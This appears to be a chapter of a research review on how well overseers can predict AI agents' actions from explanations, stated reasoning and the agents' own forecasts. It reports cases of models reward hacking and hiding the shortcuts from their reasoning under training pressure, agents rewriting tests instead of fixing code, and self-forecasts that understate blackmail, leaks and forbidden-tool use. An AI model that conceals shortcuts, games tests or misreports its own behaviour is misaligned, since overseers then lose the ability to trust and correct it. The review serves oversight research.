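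When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most variation by checking only those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge. The result is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

The similarity scores give partial credit, so they don't measure the highest accuracy that a predictor could reach. To estimate that limit for exact sequences, a tester can find q, the probability that two runs match completely. The limit is the probability of the most common sequence, which lies between q and √q. For example, if an agent follows one sequence in 70% of runs, another in 20% and a third in 10%, then q = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The limit must lie between 0.54 and 0.73, and it is 0.70.

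Ten runs per task gave only moderately reliable estimates, and Yagubyan recommends at least 30. The models studied, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. Real tools may return different results from one run to the next, which could make the agents less consistent than they were in the study.

### Early studies with game-playing agents

The earliest of these experiments with people came before language-model agents and used small programs that had learned a game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a score. These programs couldn't write explanations. The results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about agents, but they still show how people use explanations of an agent's decisions.

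In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people predict 14 decisions by an agent that controlled a tank. At each decision, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, which contained enemy or friendly objects. The participants, none of whom had studied AI, predicted each decision and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which showed what had influenced the agent, and a third saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each option, divided by source. A fourth group saw both. The explanations came after each prediction, so people could only use them to predict later decisions.

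At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. But no group's predictions showed any sign of improving over the 14 decisions. Everyone seems to have seen the decisions in the same order, so harder decisions towards the end could have hidden some learning. When Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed the data with partial credit, they still found no significant difference in prediction between the groups.

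The averages hide large differences between decisions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

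When the agent did something that seemed unnatural, most people in every group were wrong. At one decision, 77% failed to predict that it would attack a fort instead of an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time. The agent generally ignored tanks if there was another enemy to attack. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that people who had seen the bars did better at all three decisions involving tanks. The bars showed that the agent expected more points from destroying a fort. An explanation can therefore help people predict a particular oddity in an agent's behaviour even if it makes no difference to their average score. This is another reason to have a separate score for cases in which the agent does something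 people don't expect.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, got a better result with 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. People could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. For example, if they asked why it hadn't built barracks, the answer was that having more supply depots would eventually help it destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software produced these answers from a diagram of causes and effects in the game. The researchers drew the links by hand, and the software learned the strength of each link from the agent's experience.

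Participants then watched eight new clips and chose the agent's next action from three options, or answered "I don't know". They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". People given causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and people given no explanation averaged 8.53, barely more than the 8 points they would have got by always answering "I don't know". When the researchers gave no points for that answer, the averages were 10.90 and 8.47, so people were right 68% of the time with causal explanations and 53% of the time with no explanation.

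That is a gain of 15 points, larger than the 4 to 11 points that Mayne and colleagues found for language models' explanations of single answers. The tests are too different to compare closely, and choosing from three options is easier than predicting an unrestricted action. People did slightly worse when the agent's behaviour was new to them than when they had seen something similar in training. The explanations did not significantly affect how much people trusted the agent.

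### Explanations from a copy of the agent

Another way to explain an agent is to train a simpler program to imitate it and then explain the program. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, did this for agents that search a simulated building for victims. One agent clears rubble and another treats the victims. The method has three steps:

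1. Train a decision tree, which is a set of yes-or-no rules, to choose the same actions as the agent.
2. For the current situation, pick out the rules that lead the tree to its choice.
3. Give those rules to a language model, which writes an explanation in ordinary prose.

Suppose an agent moves east, past some rubble. If the tree's rules only check for unexplored rooms, the explanation will be that the agent is exploring and will leave the rubble for later. The same move could come from an agent that clears rubble as soon as it can.

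In an experiment with 29 people, each participant predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations from the tree as with no explanation. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. There was no significant difference between these explanations and those written by a human expert, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

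Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's actions, without the tree. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with explanations from the tree as with these. Since explanations from the tree only multiplied the odds by four compared with no explanation, those written without it seem to have made people's predictions worse. Yet people didn't significantly prefer the explanations from the tree. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

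A test with GPT-4 as the predictor suggests why the tree helped. GPT-4 explained the current action and then used its explanation to forecast the next one. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, each based on 20 cases.

| Agent's strategy and situation | Explanation from the tree | Explanation from example actions | Explanation from neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear rubble first, goal still some steps away | 80 | 65 | 55 |
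| Clear rubble first, goal reached with this action | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Clear rubble first, action fits both strategies | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Explore first, goal still some steps away | 95 | 60 | 65 |
| Explore first, goal reached with this action | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Explore first, action fits both strategies | 90 | 5 | 30 |

When an action fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent would clear rubble and rescue people first, as most readers would expect of a rescue robot. It was right about agents that did so, but without the rules from the tree it was usually wrong about agents that explored first.

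The second row shows a limit on how far ahead an explanation can help. The tree's rules explain why the agent is taking its current action, but they may not cover what it will do once that action achieves the goal, and accuracy fell to 40%. The coding assistant's note about auth.py has the same weakness once the assistant has made the edit.

Explanations sometimes contained invented facts, and Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything false or illogical. They found no significant relationship between the explanations people marked and the ones that contained false information, and concluded that people can't reliably detect it. The odds that people marked an explanation were 1.6 times as high if it contained an invention, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. The participants weren't reliable, but the study can't show that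 they had no ability to spot inventions. Inventions also had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's predictions.

The format of an explanation can matter even if its content stays the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people videos of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. People predicted the car's next few actions in four situations, choosing from options such as "move right and speed up". They then repeated the task with the car's complete set of rules, presented as either a decision tree, a program or one of two versions of written text.

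The score took people's confidence into account:

score = Σ cₐ × δₐ − Σ c_b × δ_b, summed over the four situations

Here δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and a and b stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who becomes more confident in a wrong prediction loses points, so the score is useful for detecting false confidence.

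People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the simplified text, after adjusting for how well they had done without an explanation. But people rated the simplified text as more useful. The tree had only three levels and fully described how the car made decisions. A language-model agent's behaviour won't fit into such a small tree, and a larger one might lose its advantage over text.

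An explanation should also be more useful than what a predictor could learn by watching the agent. Jha and colleagues developed a method called ROTE, in which a language model watches an agent's actions and writes many short programs that could have produced them. The method then gives each program λ a weight based on the observed history h:

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ), multiplied over all the actions observed

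Here oᵢ is what the agent saw at step i and aᵢ is what it did. Shorter programs start with a higher weight. A program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε equally among the others. If ε is 0.1 and there are five possible actions, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.025, so programs that don't fit the agent quickly lose weight. In one example, a household robot picks up a toy, and it isn't clear whether it is tidying the bedroom or taking toys to the living room. When it puts the toy on a chair in the living room, the second explanation becomes the more likely of the two.

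ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than other automated methods and predicted human players as well as people did, without using any explanations from the agents. So if an overseer will have seen an agent work before, the tester should let predictors watch some earlier runs in both conditions, with and without the explanation.

### Agents that are better than their predictors

In most of these experiments, people could understand the task at least as well as the agent did. Overseers may also have to predict an agent more skilled than they are, whose best actions look like mistakes. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person.

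The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts, which they define as patterns in its internal activity that lead to a particular plan. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI system could learn to use it. For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where they are already attacking, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

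Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept. After that, their moves matched AlphaZero's more often. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans, even where these went against the usual principles of chess. So people can learn to anticipate some decisions of an agent stronger than they are from well-chosen examples, without a written explanation.

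The evidence is limited because there were only four players, all among the best in the world. The researchers also selected concepts that could be taught, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's play would remain unpredictable. The players were solving chess puzzles, so a player who only got better at finding strong moves would also have matched AlphaZero more often. Getting better in that way wouldn't help an overseer predict a stronger agent's mistakes, or what it would do if its goal differed from the overseer's.

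## Whether language-model agents act on the reasons and plans they state

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's plans from its moves, but a language-model agent usually writes something before it acts. An overseer who forecasts the next action from that text relies on the agent's stated decision following from its reasoning, and on its action matching that decision. Suppose the coding assistant reasons that the retry path never refreshes an expired token. If it then announces that it will rewrite the test, its stated decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. If it announces an edit to auth.py but rewrites the test, its action doesn't match its stated decision.

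### From stated decision to action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested both links on language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. To check whether an agent does what it says, a tester only has to compare its stated decision with its action. The hard part is finding that decision in a page of reasoning.

Wang tried two methods of identifying the agent's stated decision. The first used a free-text parser that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and kept the last one it found. The second had the agent write its decision on a separate line, after the word DECISION, just before the action itself. The table shows how often the stated decision and the action differed, and the share of responses in which each method found a decision.

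| Model | Mismatch, free text (%) | Responses read, free text (%) | Mismatch, decision tag (%) | Responses read, decision tag (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 51 | 0.7 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 76 | 1.8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7 | 1.4 | 62 |

The decisions that the free-text parser extracts from Haiku's writing differ from Haiku's actions about a quarter of the time, nearly always because the parser misread the text. For example, if an agent writes that it could call but that raising is stronger, software that looks for phrases can easily record the decision as a call.

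The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite because both of its figures appear to come from the same 441 decisions. The confidence interval on Haiku's 0.7% is too narrow for a sample of that size, so the figure probably includes a later run in which Haiku wrote short labelled lines instead of free reasoning. DeepSeek's 1.4% excludes the 38% of responses that had no readable tag, which may have been less consistent.

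The test was also easy, because the agent wrote its decision and its action in the same response, with nothing in between, and had to do little more than repeat a word. A coding agent that announces a plan and carries it out over twenty tool calls has many more chances to depart from it. For such an agent, the tag should name the tool and any argument that could cause harm, such as the file it will change. The tester should report mismatches by how far ahead the agent announced the decision.

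### From reasoning to decision

To test whether a decision follows from the reasoning, someone has to work out what the reasoning implies. Poker makes this possible because a simple rule can turn two numbers into a decision. One is the agent's equity, roughly its chance of winning the hand. The other is the pot odds:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If a player must pay 10 chips to stay in a hand with 50 chips in the pot, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang had Haiku write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. A simulation then estimated the true equity and the correct action under the rule.

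Haiku chose the recommended action in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. The next table breaks down the errors for which all four lines were readable, along with those from the same test on DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Cause of the error | Haiku 4.5, 653 errors (%) | DeepSeek-Reasoner, 466 errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8 | 51.5 |
| Decision contradicts the agent's own rule and numbers | 33.4 | 8.4 |
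| Close call | 28.8 | 40.1 |

Only the middle row covers decisions that don't follow from the reasoning. In one case, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, then restated the rule, which clearly implied a raise. It called instead, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength". Someone who read the first three lines and applied the rule would have wrongly predicted a raise.

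Haiku contradicted itself in this way in 218 decisions, or 11.3% of the total, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek. These figures are minimums because Wang looked for contradictions only among decisions that differed from the recommended action. A decision that broke the agent's own rule but matched the recommendation was not counted.

In 99.5% of Haiku's contradictions, the rule implied a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. Wang considers this the most robust finding, since arithmetic mistakes would make Haiku too bold as well as too cautious. But raising is the boldest option in the game, so any departure from it has to be more cautious. The asymmetry would be more convincing if the paper also reported how often the rule implied a fold or a call and Haiku complied. Even so, a predictor can learn from the pattern to expect a call where Haiku's numbers favour a raise.

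Wang attributes the contradictions to cautious language overriding the rule. In the published example, though, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision, so it can't have caused the decision. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats. Contradictions fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and Haiku chose the recommended action 68.8% of the time, up from 60.6%.

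Putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably help. Flash-Lite followed the rule in 49.3% of decisions when the prompt contained it and 55.9% when it didn't. In both conditions, though, the agent had to answer without writing any reasoning. An overseer who knows an agent's instructions therefore can't assume that it will apply them.

Most tasks given to agents have no rule that determines the right decision. A tester can still remove the decision from an agent's reasoning and ask people or a language model which action the reasoning supports. Their answers will be less certain than a calculation, so several readers should judge each case, and the tester should leave out cases where they disagree.

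### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

An agent's decision can follow from its stated reasoning even if the reasoning didn't influence it, because the agent may have already favoured the action and written reasons to fit. A researcher can test for influence by replacing the reasoning and checking whether the agent's action changes.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that reasoning affected what small Qwen models did when they had to move files, some of them locked. The study paired cases that differed in whether a file was locked and swapped the reasoning between them. The actions largely followed the supplied reasoning. In another set of cases, the lock changed once before the decision. When Qwen3-8B had to act on these without reasoning, it tended to go by the outdated state, moving the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4.

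But the statement that seems most important to a reader may not determine the action. When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair, presumably because the rest of the model's reasoning still supported the original move. An overseer who predicts the action only from the words "the file is unlocked" is relying on a statement that had almost no effect by itself.

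*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents in simple grid worlds. When their reasoning was replaced with reasoning from another decision, the agents took the action from that other decision. Their preferences among actions also sharpened around a particular point in the reasoning, but changes in their individual beliefs did not consistently explain the shifts. So a forecast from the end of the reasoning should be more accurate than one from the beginning, though it leaves the overseer less time to intervene.

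### Why a sincere plan can still mispredict

An agent can follow its plan faithfully and still do something the reader did not expect, if the reader and the agent understand the situation differently. This is easiest to observe when one model writes the plan and another carries it out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied such pairs in two grid games. One was Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck by pushing a box into the wrong place.

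In one Sokoban run, the planner set a sub-goal that required a push to the right and then a move up. The actor was trying to follow the sub-goal, but it misread a box's position by one column and pushed right twice, which made the puzzle unsolvable. Anyone who saw the board as the planner did would have predicted the second move wrong.

The researchers detected these disagreements by having both models fill in the same short form about the game's state, including which objects were present and whether an action was possible. Software compared the two forms whenever one model handed over to the other and both had seen the same picture. Any difference counted as a mismatch.

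At least one mismatch occurred in 85.0% of failed runs. The actor failed to follow the plan in 31.1%, and poor planning or execution ability appeared in 8.4%. These figures overlap because a run could have more than one problem. Mismatches were common even when the actor followed the plan, occurring in 82.9% of the runs in which it always pursued its sub-goal.

The 85.0% figure doesn't show that disagreement between the two forms caused the failures, because a long run has many handovers at which they could disagree. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, the forms disagreed at 26.5% of handovers. If disagreements were independent, a run with six handovers would have an 84% chance of at least one, whether it succeeded or failed.

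An experiment that changed what the actor knew provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol sub-goals that were impossible to reach from the current position. It handed control back to the planner in 0.4% of cases, and in 94.5% when it also received correct facts about the game. Giving it random facts or irrelevant text instead made no difference. In full runs with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6-terra as actor, giving both models the true state cut mismatches from 61.9% to 7.3% of handovers and raised the success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%. Some of that improvement must come from correcting mistakes the models shared, since the true state fixes those too.

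The models disagreed partly because they misread pictures. When the researchers described the game in text instead, the mismatch rate fell to 9.6% for a pair of Opus 5 models. For a pair of GPT-5.6-sol models, it fell from 41.6% of handovers to 2.5%. Coding agents work mostly with text, so they may have fewer disagreements of this kind.

An agent can sincerely state a plan and then drop it after learning something new. For example, a coding assistant may write that it will add a token refresh to auth.py before it has read the whole file. If it then finds that the refresh is already there, it will do something else, and a forecast based on the stated plan will be wrong. An overseer can ask the assistant to list the facts its plan depends on and have software check them against the code. If one is false, the assistant will probably abandon the plan within a few steps.

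The usual measure of whether an agent follows its plan can miss changes to that plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates plan quality from plan adherence, which is how closely the agent's actions match its planned steps. If the agent revises its plan, the paper compares its later actions with the new version. That is sensible for diagnosing an agent, but someone who forecast the run from the original plan would be wrong even if the agent's adherence was perfect. A prediction test should therefore score the run against the plan that the predictor read. Jia and colleagues also had to leave out plan adherence for two of the three systems they studied, because those systems' records contained no explicit plan.

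### Knowing that a tool is needed without calling it

An agent may also judge a situation correctly and then not act on that judgment. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured this for 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In one condition, the model could not carry out the task and had to say which external tools it would need. In the other, it did the task and could choose whether to call tools. The researchers compared the model's choices in both conditions with the tools the task required.

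For example, a model asked for today's weather in Paris might correctly state that it needs a weather service, but then make up an answer without calling one. It can also make the opposite mistake, such as looking up the capital of France after correctly judging that it doesn't need a tool for that.

The table covers only tasks on which the model's judgment was correct and gives the percentage on which it then acted wrongly, calculated from the study's results.

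| Model | Wrong action when tools were needed (%) | Wrong action when no tool was needed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 6 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 45 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 4 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 82 |

When a task needed tools, most errors were failures to call one, though the figures also include calls to the wrong tool. Reasoning before acting cut Qwen's error rate from 45% to 4%. But when no tool was needed, most of these models usually called one anyway. These calls often didn't harm the answer, but they would still make a forecast of the agent's actions wrong, and they could send private data to an outside service.

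The left-hand column may overstate how much the models knew. Without reasoning, Qwen's judgments about which tools it needed were right on 97% of the tasks that required tools but only 8% of those that required none. It seems to have answered almost every time that it needed a tool, so when it failed to call one, it was not necessarily ignoring something it had worked out. GPT-5 is a better example because its judgments were right more than 90% of the time on both kinds of task.

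Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that agents don't always use the information they have. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games with hidden information often held useful information internally but did not reliably use it to choose an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found much the same in grid worlds. An overseer who confirms that an agent has understood the situation therefore still has to check what it does. Li, Yue and colleagues asked the models what a task needed, not what they would do, so a model might still predict its own mistakes correctly.

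### How training can weaken the signal

Training can also make an agent's reasoning less informative about its actions. Developers often reward a model for completing tasks, and the model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects. If the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut, an overseer can predict it. But if training also penalizes reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

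Google found this in a small training run that had accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

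Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have seen a 10% drop and might have concluded that the model was improving.

The run was not part of any model that Google released, so its figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals a shortcut. An earlier OpenAI paper, which thezvi discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reported the same effect. Models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning and continued to cheat. Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that such incidents can make deliberate misbehaviour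 look accidental, and that later models may partly inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected reasoning.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even if training doesn't penalize what the reasoning mentions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a KL penalty, a common training technique that discourages a model from writing text very different from what it would have written before training. The models learned to cheat on their tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them, probably because the penalty kept the reasoning close to its original form while the reward for cheating was large enough to change the final answer.

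Training can also push the other way, as Counterfactual Simulation Training does by rewarding reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's answers. Before relying on an agent's reasoning, an overseer should ask its developer whether any part of the training scored the reasoning, on purpose or by accident. The overseer can also test for concealment by giving the agent tasks with a tempting shortcut that leaves traces in its work. The measure is then:

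silent share = shortcuts the reasoning doesn't mention / all shortcuts found in the agent's work

The tester has to find the shortcuts by inspecting the code or the tool calls. If the tester relies on the model's reasoning to find them, shortcuts missing from the reasoning won't be counted, and their share will always look close to zero. The tester also needs to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model, since in Google's run the share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled over a single round of training.

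## Asking an agent to forecast its own behaviour

The coding assistant's notes cover only its next few actions. An overseer may also want to know about situations that haven't come up yet, such as how often the assistant would rewrite a test if it couldn't fix the code. The overseer could ask the assistant for a self-forecast, which is a target's advance statement of what it would do in a described situation. Self-forecasts take almost no effort to collect, and they would be most useful where a real test is too expensive or dangerous to run. But a model can give a sensible answer from general knowledge of AI systems, without knowing anything specific about itself.

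### Measured rates and control questions

To check a self-forecast, a tester has to know how the model actually behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, split each test into conditions and measured how often the behaviour occurred in each one. In their sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and they measured how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. They then asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer.

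They scored the forecasts in two main ways. The first is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, which is high if the model knows where it misbehaves most. The second is bias:

bias = average of (forecast rate − measured rate)

Suppose the coding assistant rewrites the test in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of runs on four kinds of project, and its forecasts are 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is 1, but the bias is −10 percentage points. If it forecasts 0% for all four kinds, it hasn't distinguished between them, and Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation as zero.

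A high correlation still wouldn't show that the model knows itself. If most models give in more easily on law than on mathematics, any model that knows this about AI assistants will forecast its own behaviour fairly well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared self-forecasts with several controls:

- the model's answer to the same question about "capable AI agents in general"
- the average of other models' forecasts about themselves
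- forecasts by an outside model that had read the target's record
- the average measured behaviour of other models in the same conditions

The fourth control doesn't involve consulting the target, but it requires results from other models tested in those conditions. An overseer won't have those results in a completely new situation.

### What the self-forecasts were worth

The study covered nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

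When models saw only a description of the situation, their forecasts of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04 on average). Asking the same question about AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.16. When the models saw their own measured rates in other conditions, the correlation for self-forecasts rose to 0.19, but an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. The self-forecasts were best when the models saw the exact test items, and the table gives the correlations for that version.

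| Behaviour | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Average behaviour of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
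| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing the customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the rates. Removing the model from the question made no detectable difference to the average, and the 95% confidence interval puts any advantage of self-forecasts at no more than 0.03. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted the target better (0.35) than its own forecasts did, although some of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors.

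One possible excuse for the models is that they had nothing distinctive to know about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. The share was about 4% for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, so a model could hardly have shown any self-knowledge there. It was about 97% for the airline's rules, where models behaved very differently from one another and still forecast themselves poorly. However, that evaluation had only seven test conditions, so its correlations are very uncertain.

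On the four agentic evaluations (the last four rows above), the models saw only the opening state of each run, so they didn't know what a customer would say next or what a tool would return. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that the forecasts there may have been weak partly because long interactions are hard to predict. That can't explain why the models forecast rates near 0% for blackmail and leaks, because the opening state in those scenarios contained the full instructions and every email.

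Larger models were not clearly better at forecasting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-forecasts was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement can't be ruled out.

An overseer could also rehearse by having another model write similar scenarios, then running the target on them. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its average correlation was only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on the blackmail and leak scenarios, the best result of any method there. When the model writing the rehearsals could see the real scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.27, apparently because that model copied the look of an email inbox but left out the pressure that led models to misbehave. A rehearsal therefore has to recreate the choice the agent will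 face, even if the details differ.

### Forecasts that flatter the model

Self-forecasts also tended to favour the model making them. When models had only a description, they underestimated their use of forbidden tools by an average of 42 percentage points. Across the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 points lower than their forecasts for AI agents in general. When they had the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher rates for themselves than for agents in general.

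The two questions seem to get different kinds of answer. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers to the "you" question were exactly 0%, compared with 49% for the same question about AI agents in general. A model that answers 0% may be stating a policy, much as a person might say "I don't lie", whereas a question about AI agents calls for an estimate. For the forbidden tools, this effect hid useful information. The models' forecasts were almost useless when the question was about themselves (a correlation of 0.06) but much better when it was about agents in general (0.43).

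Asking about a behaviour more explicitly can make an agent's denial worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing high-scoring wrong answers was 75% when the prompt described the behaviour vaguely, but 0% when the prompt explicitly described it as picking a wrong answer for points.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general because this removes much of the flattering bias and predicts at least as well. But the forecasts aren't more accurate in absolute terms. For forecasts made from a description, the average error was 27 points with the general question and 25 with the personal one, partly because answers to the general question overestimated some behaviours, including choosing high-scoring wrong answers, by 31 points. An overseer can use the general question to avoid false reassurance, but shouldn't treat the resulting percentage as a measured rate.

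### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Other researchers have found that models have some private knowledge of their own behaviour. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second word. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same record of that behaviour did, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection.

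In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have the same ability without special training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word among the first ten of its own response. In another, it reads its own response to a question and picks which of five wordings of the question produced it. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so that they couldn't produce the response first and copy from it. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

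A third task is closer to what an overseer would ask. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 an ethical dilemma with two options and recorded how often it chose each one after reasoning. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to decisions it hasn't yet worked out.

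That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because the measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If GPT-5.2 chose the first option in 70% of runs, an immediate answer that gave that option a 99% probability would have an error of 0.78, while a forecast of 50% would have an error of 0.08. Asking the model to predict itself might simply have made it less confident.

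In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity. In one experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's response. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for "bread" before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on something about its earlier internal state.

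The ability was unreliable. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. These experiments also concern a model's current internal state, and a model that can report that state may still be unable to forecast its behaviour next week.

### How both findings can hold

In one line of research, Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues mostly gave the model one prompt and asked about its response to that prompt. The computation that reads the prompt would also begin the response, so information about the response may already be available. The other line of research asks for a rate across hundreds of situations, which isn't available in this way. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model could know such a rate only if it had learned it as a fact, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. Training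 does include plenty of text about how AI assistants behave, which would explain why the forecasts are so generic. Blandfort and Pawar haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results of their attempts to train self-knowledge. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not forecasts of rates.

Explaining a decision the model has just made is easier still. The model has access to the case and its own answer, and it may be able to draw on traces of the computation that produced the answer, as Opus 4.1 seems to have done with "bread". In Mayne and colleagues' swap test, which involved this situation, a model's own explanations were slightly more useful to predictors than another model's.

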